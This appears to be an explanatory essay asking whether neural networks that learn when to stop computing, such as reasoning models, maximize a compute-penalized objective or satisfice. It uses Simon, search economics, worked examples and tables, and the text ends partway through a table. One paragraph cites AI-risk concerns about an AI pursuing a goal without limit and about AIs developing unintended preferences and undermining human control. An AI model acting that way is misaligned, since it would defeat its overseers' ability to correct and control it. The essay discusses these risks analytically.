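# Is a neural network that learns when to stop computing a maximizer or a satisficer?

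## Networks that decide when to stop, and what it means to maximize or to satisfice

Most neural networks do the same amount of computation on every input because they pass it through a fixed number of layers. Some networks instead learn how long to compute before they answer. The most widely used of these today are reasoning models, large language models that write out intermediate steps before a final answer and write many more steps for some questions than for others. A natural description of such a network is that it stops when its answer is good enough, but people disagree about whether this is right or whether the network is really maximizing something that includes a penalty for computation.

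*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports how much text R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes on easy and hard problems. R1 tends to write fewer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) when asked what 1+1 is. It averaged 8,793 tokens on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, with fewer than 7,000 for the simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. No engineer wrote a rule tying length to difficulty. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers, for keeping to a format and mostly to one language, and, on general requests, for being helpful and harmless. None of these rewards penalized length.

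DeepSeek did limit outputs to 32,768 tokens. For R1-Zero, a sister model that learned to reason by trial and reward alone, response length jumped when the company doubled the limit late in training. So the limit mattered, though it didn't specify how to divide tokens among questions. Commercial models now work similarly. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes a model that "decides for itself whether to think and how much", while the developer sets a general level of effort.

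Length tracks difficulty less closely than R1's figures suggest. DeepSeek plotted the tokens R1 used to reach correct answers, but failed attempts can get shorter as problems get harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that the average length of failed attempts at mathematics problems fell from 79,100 tokens at the easiest level to 54,800 at the hardest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's simplest interpretation is that models give up on a line of reasoning sooner when the problem is hard. *Position* (2025), a critique of treating these tokens as thought, adds that length can appear to track difficulty on problems like those in training, but that the correlation breaks down on unfamiliar ones because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network was trained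 on and those it later meets.

### How a network comes to stop when it does

A neural network contains a large set of numbers, its weights, that fix how it turns inputs into outputs. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad, and run an algorithm called gradient descent to bring it down. For each weight $w$ the algorithm works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss $L$, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

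$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this method to train networks with an extra output, called a halting unit, that governs when computation ends. The loss included an added penalty for computing time.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where engineers can score a finished attempt but cannot supply the right output at every step. The score is the reward. The network is then a policy: a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible next action. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In R1's training the policy wrote 16 outputs to each question, and DeepSeek's algorithm compared each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

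$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

It then adjusted the weights to make outputs with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less so, within limits that kept each update small. Suppose that on some question the 3,000-token outputs fail and the 12,000-token outputs succeed. The update reinforces what the longer outputs did, including continuing for longer, so length can grow as a by-product of correctness.

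A halting rule decides, after each step of computation, whether a system continues or answers. Graves's networks have a halting unit for this purpose. A reasoning model like R1 has no separate part for it. The model ends its reasoning by producing a marker token, whose probability at each point comes from the same weights as everything else the model writes. Training scores the halting rule only on the questions it uses, but the network's halting disposition, meaning its stopping behavior across all the inputs it might receive, includes many cases that training never scored.

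### Two ways to sell a house

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), used a house sale to illustrate a theory of choice for people with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The owner considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. That figure is the owner's aspiration level, the standard an option must meet to be good enough. Satisficing is taking the first option that meets an aspiration level instead of looking for the best one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, in *Satisficing* (2022), a survey of the research that followed, likewise define a satisficing agent as one that searches for an alternative that meets the aspiration level "but does not optimize".

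Maximizing means choosing the option that ranks highest on some scale. A maximizing home seller does not wait forever for the highest conceivable offer, because waiting costs money. Merlo, Ortalo-Magné and Rust (2013) modeled a homeowner who wants the highest possible price net of transaction costs, and their solution includes a series of reservation prices that determine which offers the owner should accept. So a maximizer, like a satisficer, can accept the first offer that beats a threshold, in this case the current reservation price.

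The two owners can even have the same threshold. Suppose one offer arrives each week, every price between \$10,000 and \$20,000 is equally likely, and each week of waiting costs \$1,250. One more offer then improves on a price of $r$ dollars by $(20{,}000-r)^2/20{,}000$ on average. The calculating owner should hold out as long as this improvement exceeds the cost of waiting, and it equals that cost at $r = 15{,}000$. Economists use the term reservation value for the acceptance threshold that is optimal when each further draw has a cost. If Simon's owner also has a threshold of \$15,000, the two owners will accept and refuse exactly the same offers.

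The two owners behave differently when the cost of waiting changes. If waiting costs only \$200 a week, the calculating owner's threshold rises to \$18,000. An owner for whom \$15,000 is enough, perhaps because it pays off the mortgage, still sells at \$15,000. We can't tell from one sale which owner is selling, but we might be able to tell from how the threshold responds to the cost of waiting. The test is imperfect because, in Simon's account, a satisficer's aspiration level also rises when good offers come easily and falls when they don't.

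A network's current answer corresponds to the offer in hand, and another step of computation corresponds to another week. The compute penalty is the amount by which a training objective penalizes each further step or token. A compute-penalized objective combines this penalty with task loss (or reward). The marginal return is the expected improvement in the answer from one more step.

DeepSeek's report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), puts both quantities into one equation. Let $p(\ell)$ be the probability of solving a given problem after $\ell$ tokens of reasoning, and $c$ the price per token. The best length $\ell^*$ maximizes $p(\ell) - c\,\ell$. Unless that length lies at an extreme, it satisfies

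$$p'(\ell^*) = c$$

The left side is the marginal return and the right side is the compute price. The priced optimum is where the two are equal. DeepSeek's users choose an effort level, and training set a higher compute price for lower levels. At any one level, the price schedule is the same for all problems but the marginal return varies, so output lengths can differ widely. At effort 25, the model averaged 4,600 tokens on AIME 2026, a US high-school competition, and 29,100 on MathArena Apex, a collection of much harder problems. At effort 100, the averages were 11,400 and 86,100.

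R1 doesn't fit this scheme well. Its training did not penalize compute, so under the same condition it should continue as long as more tokens raise the chance of a correct answer. But it does stop, usually far below the token limit. Perhaps more tokens would no longer have helped, or perhaps training gave it a tendency to stop that doesn't depend on such a calculation.

### What "it maximizes" can mean

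The claim that a trained network maximizes can be about the training process, the network's behavior, or its internal computation. Settling the dispute depends on distinguishing these three.

*Maximization in training* means that the training process pushes an objective up or a loss down. R1 meets this description because DeepSeek's algorithm adjusted the weights to increase a quantity built from the rewards, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek ran this algorithm only during training, so it is not running when the finished model answers a question.

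*Maximization in behavior* means that the finished network's outputs score close to the best possible on the objective. Only measurement can establish this, and a network can fall short even when training worked. On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8% of problems on a single attempt, while 64 attempts at each problem produced at least one correct answer for 90.0% of them. So on some problems the model could produce a correct answer but usually didn't. DeepSeek similarly cautions that the equation above describes an optimum of the reward and that actual lengths may deviate from it. The reasons include that generation is partly random and that the effort instruction can itself change how the model reasons.

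*Maximization by the network* means that the network represents the objective and acts to serve it. To decide when to stop in this way, the network would need something inside it that works as an estimate of the marginal return on another step, and something that compares this estimate with the penalty for taking the step. Stopping near the optimum under that penalty does not prove that either exists. Economists have long argued over a similar question, whether a model of behavior must also describe the process that produces it. As Artinger and colleagues recount, Milton Friedman thought it was legitimate to assume that people act as if they were solving an optimization problem, as long as the predictions are accurate enough. Simon wanted models of how people actually make decisions.

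Suppose that in the house sale an estate agent knows the odds of each offer and the weekly cost of waiting, calculates a threshold of \$15,000, and tells the owner to take the first offer that reaches it. The agent's calculation maximizes, and the owner's results are, on average, as good as any rule could make them. But the owner only applies a standard of "good enough", without calculating anything or knowing the odds or the cost. If the weekly cost drops to \$200 and the agent never calls back, the owner will keep selling at \$15,000. The agent stands for training and the owner for the trained network. The comparison makes training look somewhat better than it is, because the agent does one exact calculation, whereas gradient descent makes many small corrections and may never arrive at the best rule.

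### Why people argue about it

The dispute matters to people who argue about AI risk. Many have long feared a machine that pursues its goal without limit. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, contrasts an AI that is asked to paint one car pink and fills whole galaxies with pink cars with one that paints the car and stops. A related concern is that AIs will develop unintended preferences and undermine human control to achieve them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the safety group Redwood Research, calls this concern central to the field. Some who doubt that AI will end in catastrophe answer that trained networks stop when a result is good enough, and point to reasoning models that deal with easy questions in a few dozen tokens. Others reply that such a network is still maximizing a score that includes a penalty for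 computation. Stopping early gives the best score, and a smaller penalty or a larger expected gain would keep the same network going. The two positions can overlap. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes an agent that stops as a maximizer would, by weighing the gains from more deliberation against the resources it uses, but still predicts that this limit will make the agent's search for strategies milder.

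On the maximization reading, a network trained with a penalty on computation only looks like a satisficer, because stopping early gets it the best total score. On the aspiration-level view, which goes back to Simon, "good enough" is a different kind of standard, which a system can apply without knowing the costs and probabilities needed to work out the best time to stop. The objection from training is that the objective describes the process that shaped the network and need not describe the network itself. How the trained network decides when to stop may fit either account or neither.

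## The case that stopping early is maximization with a price on computation

The clearest argument for the maximization reading comes from a game that Megan Kinniment, an AI researcher, described in 2022 in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. A player pays a slot machine a fixed amount for each ticket, which shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like but can cash in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number. The player has to decide when to stop buying.

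Let $z$ be the best ticket so far and $c$ the price of another. The next ticket beats $z$ with probability $1-z$. When it does, it lies on average halfway between $z$ and 1, which is an improvement of $(1-z)/2$. The expected gain from one more ticket is the product of the two:

$$(1-z)\times\frac{1-z}{2} = \frac{(1-z)^2}{2}$$

Another ticket is worth buying as long as this gain exceeds $c$. Setting the two equal and solving for $z$ gives the point at which the player should stop:

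$$z^* = 1-\sqrt{2c}$$

In this game, a player only needs to compare stopping with buying one more ticket, even if they could plan to buy several. The best ticket so far never gets worse, so the expected gain from the next one never rises. If the next ticket isn't worth its price, no later ticket will be either.

At a price of 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five reaches it, so the player buys five on average and spends 0.10. The value of the ticket they cash in is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1, so it averages 0.9 and leaves a net value of 0.8. At a price of 0.005 the threshold rises to 0.9 and the player buys ten tickets on average. Once a ticket costs 0.5, its average value, the player can expect to gain nothing by playing.

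It is no accident that the net value equals the threshold. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, a survey of the economics of searching, explain why. A player who throws away a ticket and starts again can expect to net some amount $V^*$. So the player should refuse any ticket worth less than $V^*$ and accept any ticket worth more, which makes $V^*$ the best threshold. Their formula also gives the value of using any other threshold $x$. For the ticket machine it comes to

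$$V(x) = \frac{1+x}{2} - \frac{c}{1-x}$$

where the first term is the average ticket cashed in and the second is the average amount spent. At a price of 0.02, pickier players do get better tickets, but they pay too much for them:

| Threshold | Average number of tickets bought | Average ticket cashed in | Average amount spent | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
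| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The 0.8 threshold earns the player the most money at this price. Kinniment therefore concludes that the player is "still just maximising their baseline expected payoff", even though they look like a satisficer from the outside, as the calculating house owner does.

### Search costs in economics

Economists reached the same result decades earlier. In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) asked how many sellers a buyer should visit when prices differ and each visit takes time. In one example, half the sellers charge \$2 and half charge \$3. A buyer who visits one seller pays \$2.50 on average. Visiting two and taking the lower price reduces the average to \$2.25, and visiting three reduces it to about \$2.13. Each visit saves half as much as the one before. Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of another visit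 equals the expected saving. If a visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should visit three sellers, because the third saves 12.5 cents and a fourth would save only 6.25.

In this calculation, the buyer chooses the number of visits in advance. That is wasteful, because a buyer who finds the \$2 price at the first seller has no reason to visit two more. Including the cost of the visits, a buyer who stops at the first \$2 price spends \$2.20 on average, while one who always visits three sellers spends about \$2.43.

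McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, derived a rule of this more flexible kind for an unemployed worker who receives one wage offer per period and pays $c$ for each period of search. The worker should accept the first offer that reaches a critical level $\varepsilon$, which economists call the reservation wage. It satisfies

$$c = \int_{\varepsilon}^{\infty} (x-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

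Here $\varphi(x)$ describes how likely each wage $x$ is. The right side is the average amount by which one more offer exceeds $\varepsilon$, counting offers below $\varepsilon$ as zero. With ticket numbers in place of wages, it becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^2/2$, as before. If $p$ is the chance that an offer reaches the reservation wage, the search lasts $1/p$ periods on average.

McCall used the model to explain why some people don't look for work. If search costs are high enough compared with the wages on offer, the best policy is to stay out of the labor market. A worker who holds out for months, one who takes the first decent job and one who gives up can therefore all be maximizers who face different search costs and wages.

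People who stop at the wrong time can also be maximizers who are wrong about their prospects. McCall showed that a worker who overestimates the wages on offer sets the reservation wage too high and searches too long, while one who underestimates them stops too soon. Bad timing is therefore weak evidence against maximization, at least for someone who had to guess the odds.

Some philosophers also read the economic idea of satisficing this way. Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* describes it as a heuristic for limiting search costs and so, in effect, "a mere means to maximizing expected value".

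### When the best rule is not a fixed threshold

The threshold stays fixed only if the searcher is in the same position after each refusal as before it. McMillan and Rothschild list several ways this can fail. For example, the cost of searching may rise, or the searcher may run out of good options.

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a version in which the options differ. A searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and its own odds of containing various rewards, and can keep only the best reward found. The optimal rule gives each box a reservation price, calculated much as in the ticket machine. Pandora opens the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation prices of all the boxes still closed. This order means that the level Pandora will accept falls as the search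 goes on, so Pandora may end up taking a reward that wasn't good enough to stop for earlier.

Thresholds also change when the searcher is still learning what offers to expect. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied buyers who don't know how prices are distributed and revise their beliefs after each quote. The set of prices they will accept usually grows as they search. Buyers who keep seeing high prices become discouraged, and after a finite number of visits they will accept any price.

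Learning can produce behavior that no threshold describes. Kohn and Shavell (1974), in *The Theory of Search*, imagined a searcher who draws from one of two populations without knowing which. In one population, every draw is worth 1. In the other, almost every draw is worth 3, but one in 10,000 is worth 2. If each draw costs little, a searcher who draws a 1 should stop, because every further draw will also be a 1. A searcher who draws a 2 should continue, because the next draw will almost certainly be a 3. The best policy therefore accepts a 1 or a 3 but refuses a 2. Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak (2014), in *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search*, make the general point that a good offer can be a sign that better ones are likely, and a bad offer can be a sign that they aren't.

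Kohn and Shavell proved that a weaker form of the threshold still exists. After each draw the searcher revises their beliefs, and these beliefs determine a level above which it is best to stop. In the example, this level is below 1 after a draw of 1 and close to 3 after a draw of 2. A maximizer therefore always has a threshold, but has to recalculate it as evidence comes in.

A network may be in a similar position, because it can estimate how hard a problem is only by working on it. If it maximizes, it should stop early on a hopeless problem, even with a poor answer, and keep going on a promising one, even with a decent answer. So the finding that models' failed attempts get shorter as mathematics problems get harder is consistent with maximization. It would support maximization only if longer attempts at the hardest problems would have improved the answers too little to justify the extra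 computation.

### From tickets to networks

In Kinniment's argument about AI, strategies replace the tickets. An agent with a task, such as answering a question, searches through possible answers. Each answer is worth a random amount, and the computation needed to find and evaluate it lowers the agent's utility by $c$. The agent's utility is the value of the answer it gives, minus $c$ for each answer it evaluated. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the algebra is the same as for the tickets, so the agent does best by giving the first answer worth at least $1-\sqrt{2c}$. Raising $c$ lowers this threshold. Kinniment describes the result as satisficing over strategies by an agent that is still maximizing its total expected utility. If a set of puzzles is hard enough, or $c$ is high enough, the agent may do best by not thinking at all.

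Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied this theory to language models almost literally. A common way to get better answers is to generate a fixed number, score them with a second model called a reward model, and keep the best. They treated each answer as one of Pandora's boxes. If $v$ is the score of a new answer, the optimal threshold $\tau$ satisfies

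$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,v-\tau)\big] = c$$

which is the ticket machine's condition for an arbitrary distribution of scores. Nobody knows this distribution for a new prompt, so their algorithm estimates the threshold from the answers it has seen. It deliberately uses a high estimate while the evidence is thin, and it stops when the best score so far passes the estimate. On two standard datasets it matched the reward from a fixed number of answers while generating 15–35% fewer on average. The maximization reading is correct here because the researchers wrote the stopping rule themselves. The language model only supplies the answers and has no say in when to stop.

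For networks that learn when to stop, Kinniment points to adaptive computation time, the method Graves introduced, as a simple working example of a penalty on computation. Graves trained networks to minimize

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau\,\mathcal{P}$$

In this equation $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss, $\mathcal{P}$ measures how many steps the network took, and $\tau$ is the weight on that measure. Minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing performance minus a penalty for computation. Graves similarly describes the trained network's job as learning to "trade off accuracy against speed". Kinniment also names PonderNet, a later method for learning when to stop, and PALBERT, but notes that both include an incentive to explore different stopping times.

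It isn't hard to see how training could produce the right threshold. Take a program that plays the ticket machine and whose only adjustable weight is its threshold $x$. Training nudges $x$ in whichever direction increases the average net value $V(x)$, and the slope of $V$ is

$$\frac{dV}{dx} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{c}{(1-x)^2}$$

At a price of 0.02, the slope at $x=0.5$ is 0.42, so training raises the threshold of a program that starts there. The slope at 0.9 is −1.5, so a program that starts there has its threshold lowered. Training settles where the slope is zero, at 0.8, which is also the threshold that the calculating player works out. At a price of 0.005, it would settle at 0.9.

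Tickets are independent, but steps of real reasoning build on earlier ones, and an answer may not improve at all until several steps are complete. Suppose a problem takes three steps, each step subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, and a full solution is worth 1 while a partial one is worth nothing. A rule that looks one step ahead would stop immediately, because the first step brings no improvement, whereas a maximizer would take all three steps and net 0.7. In cases like this, maximizing means comparing the value of stopping with the value of the best plan for continuing, which is much harder to estimate. Kinniment acknowledges that looking one step ahead happens to be optimal in the toy model, and that real agents may have to rely on heuristics or on simple habits from training.

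The same idea appears as a definition of a satisficer in discussions of AI risk. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer as an agent with a target. If the target is an expected nine paperclips, the agent is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. A commenter on the post instead proposed that if a maximizer's utility is "p", the number of paperclips, a satisficer's is "p-c", where c is the cost of optimization. Such an agent stops when further optimization would add less to p than to c. Another commenter replied that satisficers in this sense are maximizers that take costs into account.

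The two definitions give different results when the price on computation falls, just as the two house owners acted differently when waiting got cheaper. At the ticket machine, cutting the price to 0.00005 raises the threshold to 0.99 and the average number of tickets to 100. The commenter who proposed "p-c" accepted that an agent maximizing it might in principle never stop, though it is less likely than a pure maximizer to go on without limit.

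### What the argument assumes

The argument about the ticket machine extends to a trained network only if three premises hold. The training objective must be task performance minus a penalty for computation. Training must bring the network close to the best possible score on that objective. And a network that scores this well must itself count as a maximizer.

Only some training methods use an objective of this form. The loss for adaptive computation time has it, and so does the reward behind DeepSeek's equation for the best length of reasoning. R1's rewards do not penalize length. PonderNet is a doubtful example. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) write that they did not explicitly train their networks to minimize the number of steps. Their loss instead penalizes a network for departing from a distribution of stopping times that the engineers chose beforehand.

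Training can bring a network's score close to the maximum and still leave its stopping point well away from the optimum. At the ticket machine with a price of 0.02, every threshold from 0.74 to 0.84 gives a score within 1% of the maximum, but the average number of tickets a player buys rises from just under four to just over six across that range. A defender of the maximization reading can accept this and claim only that networks stop approximately where a maximizer would. The claim also covers only inputs like those in training.

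The remaining premise is that the description of the objective also applies to the network. Its defenders can use Friedman's "as if" standard, by which a network that stops where a "p-c" maximizer would stop is maximizing "p-c", even if it contains only a learned threshold and no calculation of marginal returns.

Like a single house sale, a single stopping point is weak evidence of maximization, because every threshold $x$ between 0 and 1 is optimal for some penalty on computation, $(1-x)^2/2$. Critics object that any satisficer could therefore be redescribed as a maximizer by choosing the penalty afterwards. The defenders' best answer is that engineers write the penalty into a network's objective before training, so researchers can calculate where a maximizer with that penalty would stop and check whether the network stops there too.

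## The case that an aspiration level is not maximization in disguise

In an appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon worked out how a seller could calculate the best threshold. He supposed that a homeowner sets an acceptance price each day and sells to the highest bidder who reaches it. The best acceptance price for any day equals what the owner can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best prices afterwards. If there is a last day on which the owner will accept any offer, the owner can calculate the best prices by working backwards from that day.

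Suppose one offer arrives each day, every price between \$10,000 and \$20,000 is equally likely, and waiting costs nothing. On the last day the owner accepts any offer and gets \$15,000 on average, so one day earlier the owner should refuse anything below \$15,000. Half of that day's offers are at least that high, and those average \$17,500, so the owner can expect \$16,250 with two days left. The owner should therefore refuse anything below \$16,250 with three days left, and anything below about \$16,950 with four.

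An owner who has these numbers only needs to compare each offer with one of them, but Simon pointed out that calculating these best thresholds requires virtually complete information about the odds of every offer on every later day. An owner without this information can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price gradually until an offer meets it, "without ever making probability calculations".

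Simon thought most real choices were like this. A maximizer has to put a value on every possible outcome and know how likely each one is, and he saw no evidence that people do this in any complex choice. He estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can go about $10^{24}$ ways. He cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 by looking for a line of play that led to a clearly won position.

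Simon also doubted that people have a single scale to maximize on. Someone choosing a job may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. A maximizer needs a rate of exchange between these, while a satisficer needs only a minimum for each. Simon granted that there would be an optimal degree of persistence if we could measure the payoff and the resources used in searching in the same units. But he objected that people generally don't know how much searching will take and have no such rate of exchange.

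This objection is weaker for a network trained on a compute-penalized objective. The engineers have already put correct answers and tokens on one scale, and the network trains on thousands of problems, so the odds can shape its weights even if nothing in the network represents them. The homeowner has no equivalent, but the network keeps this advantage only to the extent that new problems resemble the training problems.

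### Known odds and unknown odds

Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a 1956 paper. As Artinger and colleagues recount, the paper describes an organism with very limited mental abilities that survives by using a satisficing strategy suited to its surroundings. They trace two research traditions to Simon's early papers, and the maximization reading fits one of them much better than the other.

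One tradition studies choices under risk, where the searcher knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In this setting, an aspiration level can be the solution to an optimization problem. Suppose an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants to maximize the chance of hiring the best one. The best strategy is to reject the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them. The employer's standard for "good enough" is therefore the one a maximizer would use. The ticket machine example also belongs to this tradition.

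Researchers in the other tradition study choices under uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen. They also study intractable problems such as chess, where the possibilities are known but too numerous for anyone to find the best choice. They observe the rules people use and compare how well those rules and the alternatives predict new cases.

Artinger and Gigerenzer studied how dealers price used cars online. Nearly all set a high price, hold it for a fixed period and then lower it, usually by a set amount, until the car sells. A dealer may therefore offer two nearly identical cars at different prices because one has been for sale longer. A standard economic model fitted the average price and the spread of prices, but did not predict how dealers changed them. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs found that, for most taxi drivers, the rule that best predicted when they ended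 their shifts was to stop after either a fixed number of hours or a fixed income. Hourly earnings were barely predictable, so drivers would have had little information for calculating the best time to stop.

Simple rules can also outperform complicated ones. To predict whether a customer will buy again, some marketers check only whether the last purchase was within a certain number of days. Across 60 datasets from many fields, this kind of rule predicted future events better than machine learning methods that used much more information. But those methods had to learn from limited data, so the result doesn't show that the simple rule is the best possible one.

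The used-car study can also be used to defend the maximization reading. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors cut their prices sooner, which Artinger and colleagues take as a sign that the rule is adapted to its environment. A defender can argue that this adaptation happened because experience or competition pushed the dealers toward higher profits, much as training pushes a network toward a higher score.

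Training a network resembles decision-making under risk, because engineers can draw many problems from the same collection and score every attempt. After release, users bring problems that nobody anticipated. The aspiration-level view is therefore more plausible for a network's behavior on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones.

### The cost of deciding when to stop

To calculate when to stop at the priced optimum, a reasoning model would have to estimate how much its answer would improve with further reasoning, and each estimate takes tokens. If an estimate takes 200 tokens, a model that makes one after every 1,000 tokens of reasoning uses a sixth of its computation to decide whether to stop. If it makes one only every 5,000 tokens, it uses less computation on estimates but may reason for thousands of tokens too long. The best interval depends on how quickly the returns from reasoning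 fall. The model would have to estimate that too, and decide how many tokens to use on that estimate.

This is a regress, and it can end only when the model follows some rule without working out whether the rule is worth following. In his economics course slides, *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, Dean lists the regress as a disadvantage of treating limited rationality as optimization with extra constraints.

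People sometimes cut the regress short by looking only one step ahead. Artinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Gabaix and others in which participants chose among eight options with nine attributes each, uncovering the attributes one at a time. The full optimization was intractable. Participants behaved as if they searched until what they would give up by continuing exceeded the expected gain from one more attribute. Artinger and colleagues count this as a satisficing heuristic, but a maximizer makes the same kind of comparison, so the boundary between the two is less clear than the best examples of each suggest.

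Simon thought that satisficing could coexist with optimization. He wrote that an organism may have a hierarchy of rational mechanisms, in which a further rational process adjusts the aspiration level, and he asked theorists to say which level they were describing. The regress argument doesn't rule out maximization at some level, because it shows only that not every level can work by calculating the optimum.

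A good reply for trained networks is that training can do the higher-level optimization in advance. Training uses a great deal of computation, but the resulting halting rule can need very little. In adaptive computation time, for example, the halting unit is just one extra output at each step. The engineers still have to decide how long to train, and may stop when the results are good enough or the budget runs out, but the network need not repeat any of that work. This reply weakens the regress by moving the weighing of gains against drawbacks into training. Someone who holds the aspiration-level view can accept it entirely, because the trained network may only have to apply a standard.

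### Finding a price to fit any threshold

*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical critique of satisficing, reinterprets defenses of satisficing as cases of optimizing. If someone justifies choosing the good-enough option by naming a further value that only this option has, then that option is the best one by that value. The problem with this argument is that it may apply to any choice someone can justify.

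Suppose the owner sells at \$15,000 because that pays off the mortgage. This threshold is optimal if waiting costs \$1,250 a week. If waiting costs only \$200 a week, an economist can say the owner also dislikes waiting, by an amount worth \$1,050 a week. If waiting costs \$3,000 a week and the owner still holds out for \$15,000, the economist can say the owner enjoys waiting, by an amount worth \$1,750 a week. If the economist can adjust this amount after every sale, the explanation fits any threshold and so doesn't predict which one the owner will use.

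Dean notes that a satisficing model can also explain any behavior if we see only people's final choices and the order in which they searched can vary. Caplin, Dean and Martin therefore ran an experiment that recorded the search as well. Participants chose among sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". They could change their selection at any time, and they earned the value of the sum they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. This gave them a reason to always keep the best sum they had found selected.

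Most of the behavior fitted a satisficing model, in which participants went through the options one by one and stopped when a sum exceeded their threshold. The thresholds were lower when the sums were harder to work out, as the theory of optimal search predicts. But under that theory, the number of options should make no difference. As the number of options increased from ten to forty, the estimated threshold rose from 9.5 to 15.5 for the easier sums and from 6.4 to 10.8 for the harder ones. Participants responded to the difficulty of the sums roughly as maximizers would, but the maximizing model could not explain their response to the number of options.

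The objection that the maximization reading is empty is weaker when engineers set the penalty on computation before training. If the same penalty applies to every problem, the maximization reading makes predictions that could turn out false.

### Stopping when more is free

When several options are available at once, Simon's satisficers take the best one. In his appendix on house sales, for example, an owner who gets several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest. Slote went further in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), arguing that it can be rational to refuse a better option even when taking it has no downside.

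Slote's example is an afternoon snack. You had a good lunch and are neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator next to your desk has free snacks, and you know you would enjoy one. You don't take one because you are satisfied as you are, not because you are on a diet, too busy or worried about spoiling your dinner. Slote distinguishes this from asceticism, because an ascetic tries to have as little enjoyment as possible, whereas a moderate person wants a reasonable amount and no more.

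One objection is that someone who turns down a snack may not regard it as a good thing at that moment. Slote therefore adds a case with higher stakes, in which a fairy-tale hero has one wish and asks for enough money to keep the family comfortable for life. The hero knows that more money would make them better off, but keeps to the request even when asked whether they would like more. Fairy tales are full of lessons about human folly, but Slote observes that they generally don't treat this wish as foolish.

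The hero may fear offending whoever grants the wish, or fear what great wealth does to people, and would then be maximizing something broader than money. Slote agrees that some people have these motives but sees no reason to assume that everyone does. In his 1984 exchange with Slote, *Satisficing consequentialism*, Pettit argued that satisficing is irrational unless some further reason supports it. Metapsychology's review of a later essay collection, *Satisficing and Maximizing*, makes a similar point about a woman who declines chocolates after a good meal. She may be watching her weight, and so doing what is best for her overall. According to Slater's *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, philosophers have widely rejected the moral version of Slote's view for more than twenty years because it permits people to do less good than they could for no reason.

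These objections are about whether such choices are rational or right, so a network could stop this way even if Pettit is correct. If there is no penalty for computation, a maximizer continues as long as its chance of a correct answer keeps rising, while a chooser like Slote's stops once the chance is high enough. Observing when a network stops without a penalty is therefore a useful test, provided that the network could still have improved its answer when it stopped.

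### How the two rules behave on the same problems

When computation has a price, the two rules can agree on one problem and disagree on the next. Let the chance that a model has solved a problem after $n$ tokens be

$$p(n) = 0.8\,(1-e^{-n/s})$$

The chance rises quickly at first, then levels off below a ceiling of 0.8. A larger $s$ means slower progress. Let the price $c$ be 0.00001 per token, so that 1,000 tokens cost as much as one percentage point of success is worth. Setting the marginal return equal to the price gives the priced optimum:

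$$n^* = s\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.8}{c\,s}\right)$$

On a quick problem, with $s=4{,}000$, the optimum after the token penalty is about 12,000 tokens, where the chance of success is 0.76. A model with an aspiration level of 0.76 stops there too. On a slow problem, with $s=16{,}000$, the optimum is about 25,800 tokens, where the chance is 0.64, but the model with the aspiration level continues to about 47,900. Those last 22,200 tokens raise the chance by 0.12 and the penalty by 0.22. On a capped problem, where progress is as fast as on the quick one but the chance of success cannot exceed 0.5, the optimum is about 10,100 tokens. The model with the aspiration level never stops, because the chance cannot reach 0.76.

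| Problem | Priced optimum | Priced optimum at half the price | Aspiration level of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 12,000 tokens, chance 0.76 | 14,800 tokens, chance 0.78 | 12,000 tokens |
| Slow | 25,800 tokens, chance 0.64 | 36,800 tokens, chance 0.72 | 47,900 tokens |
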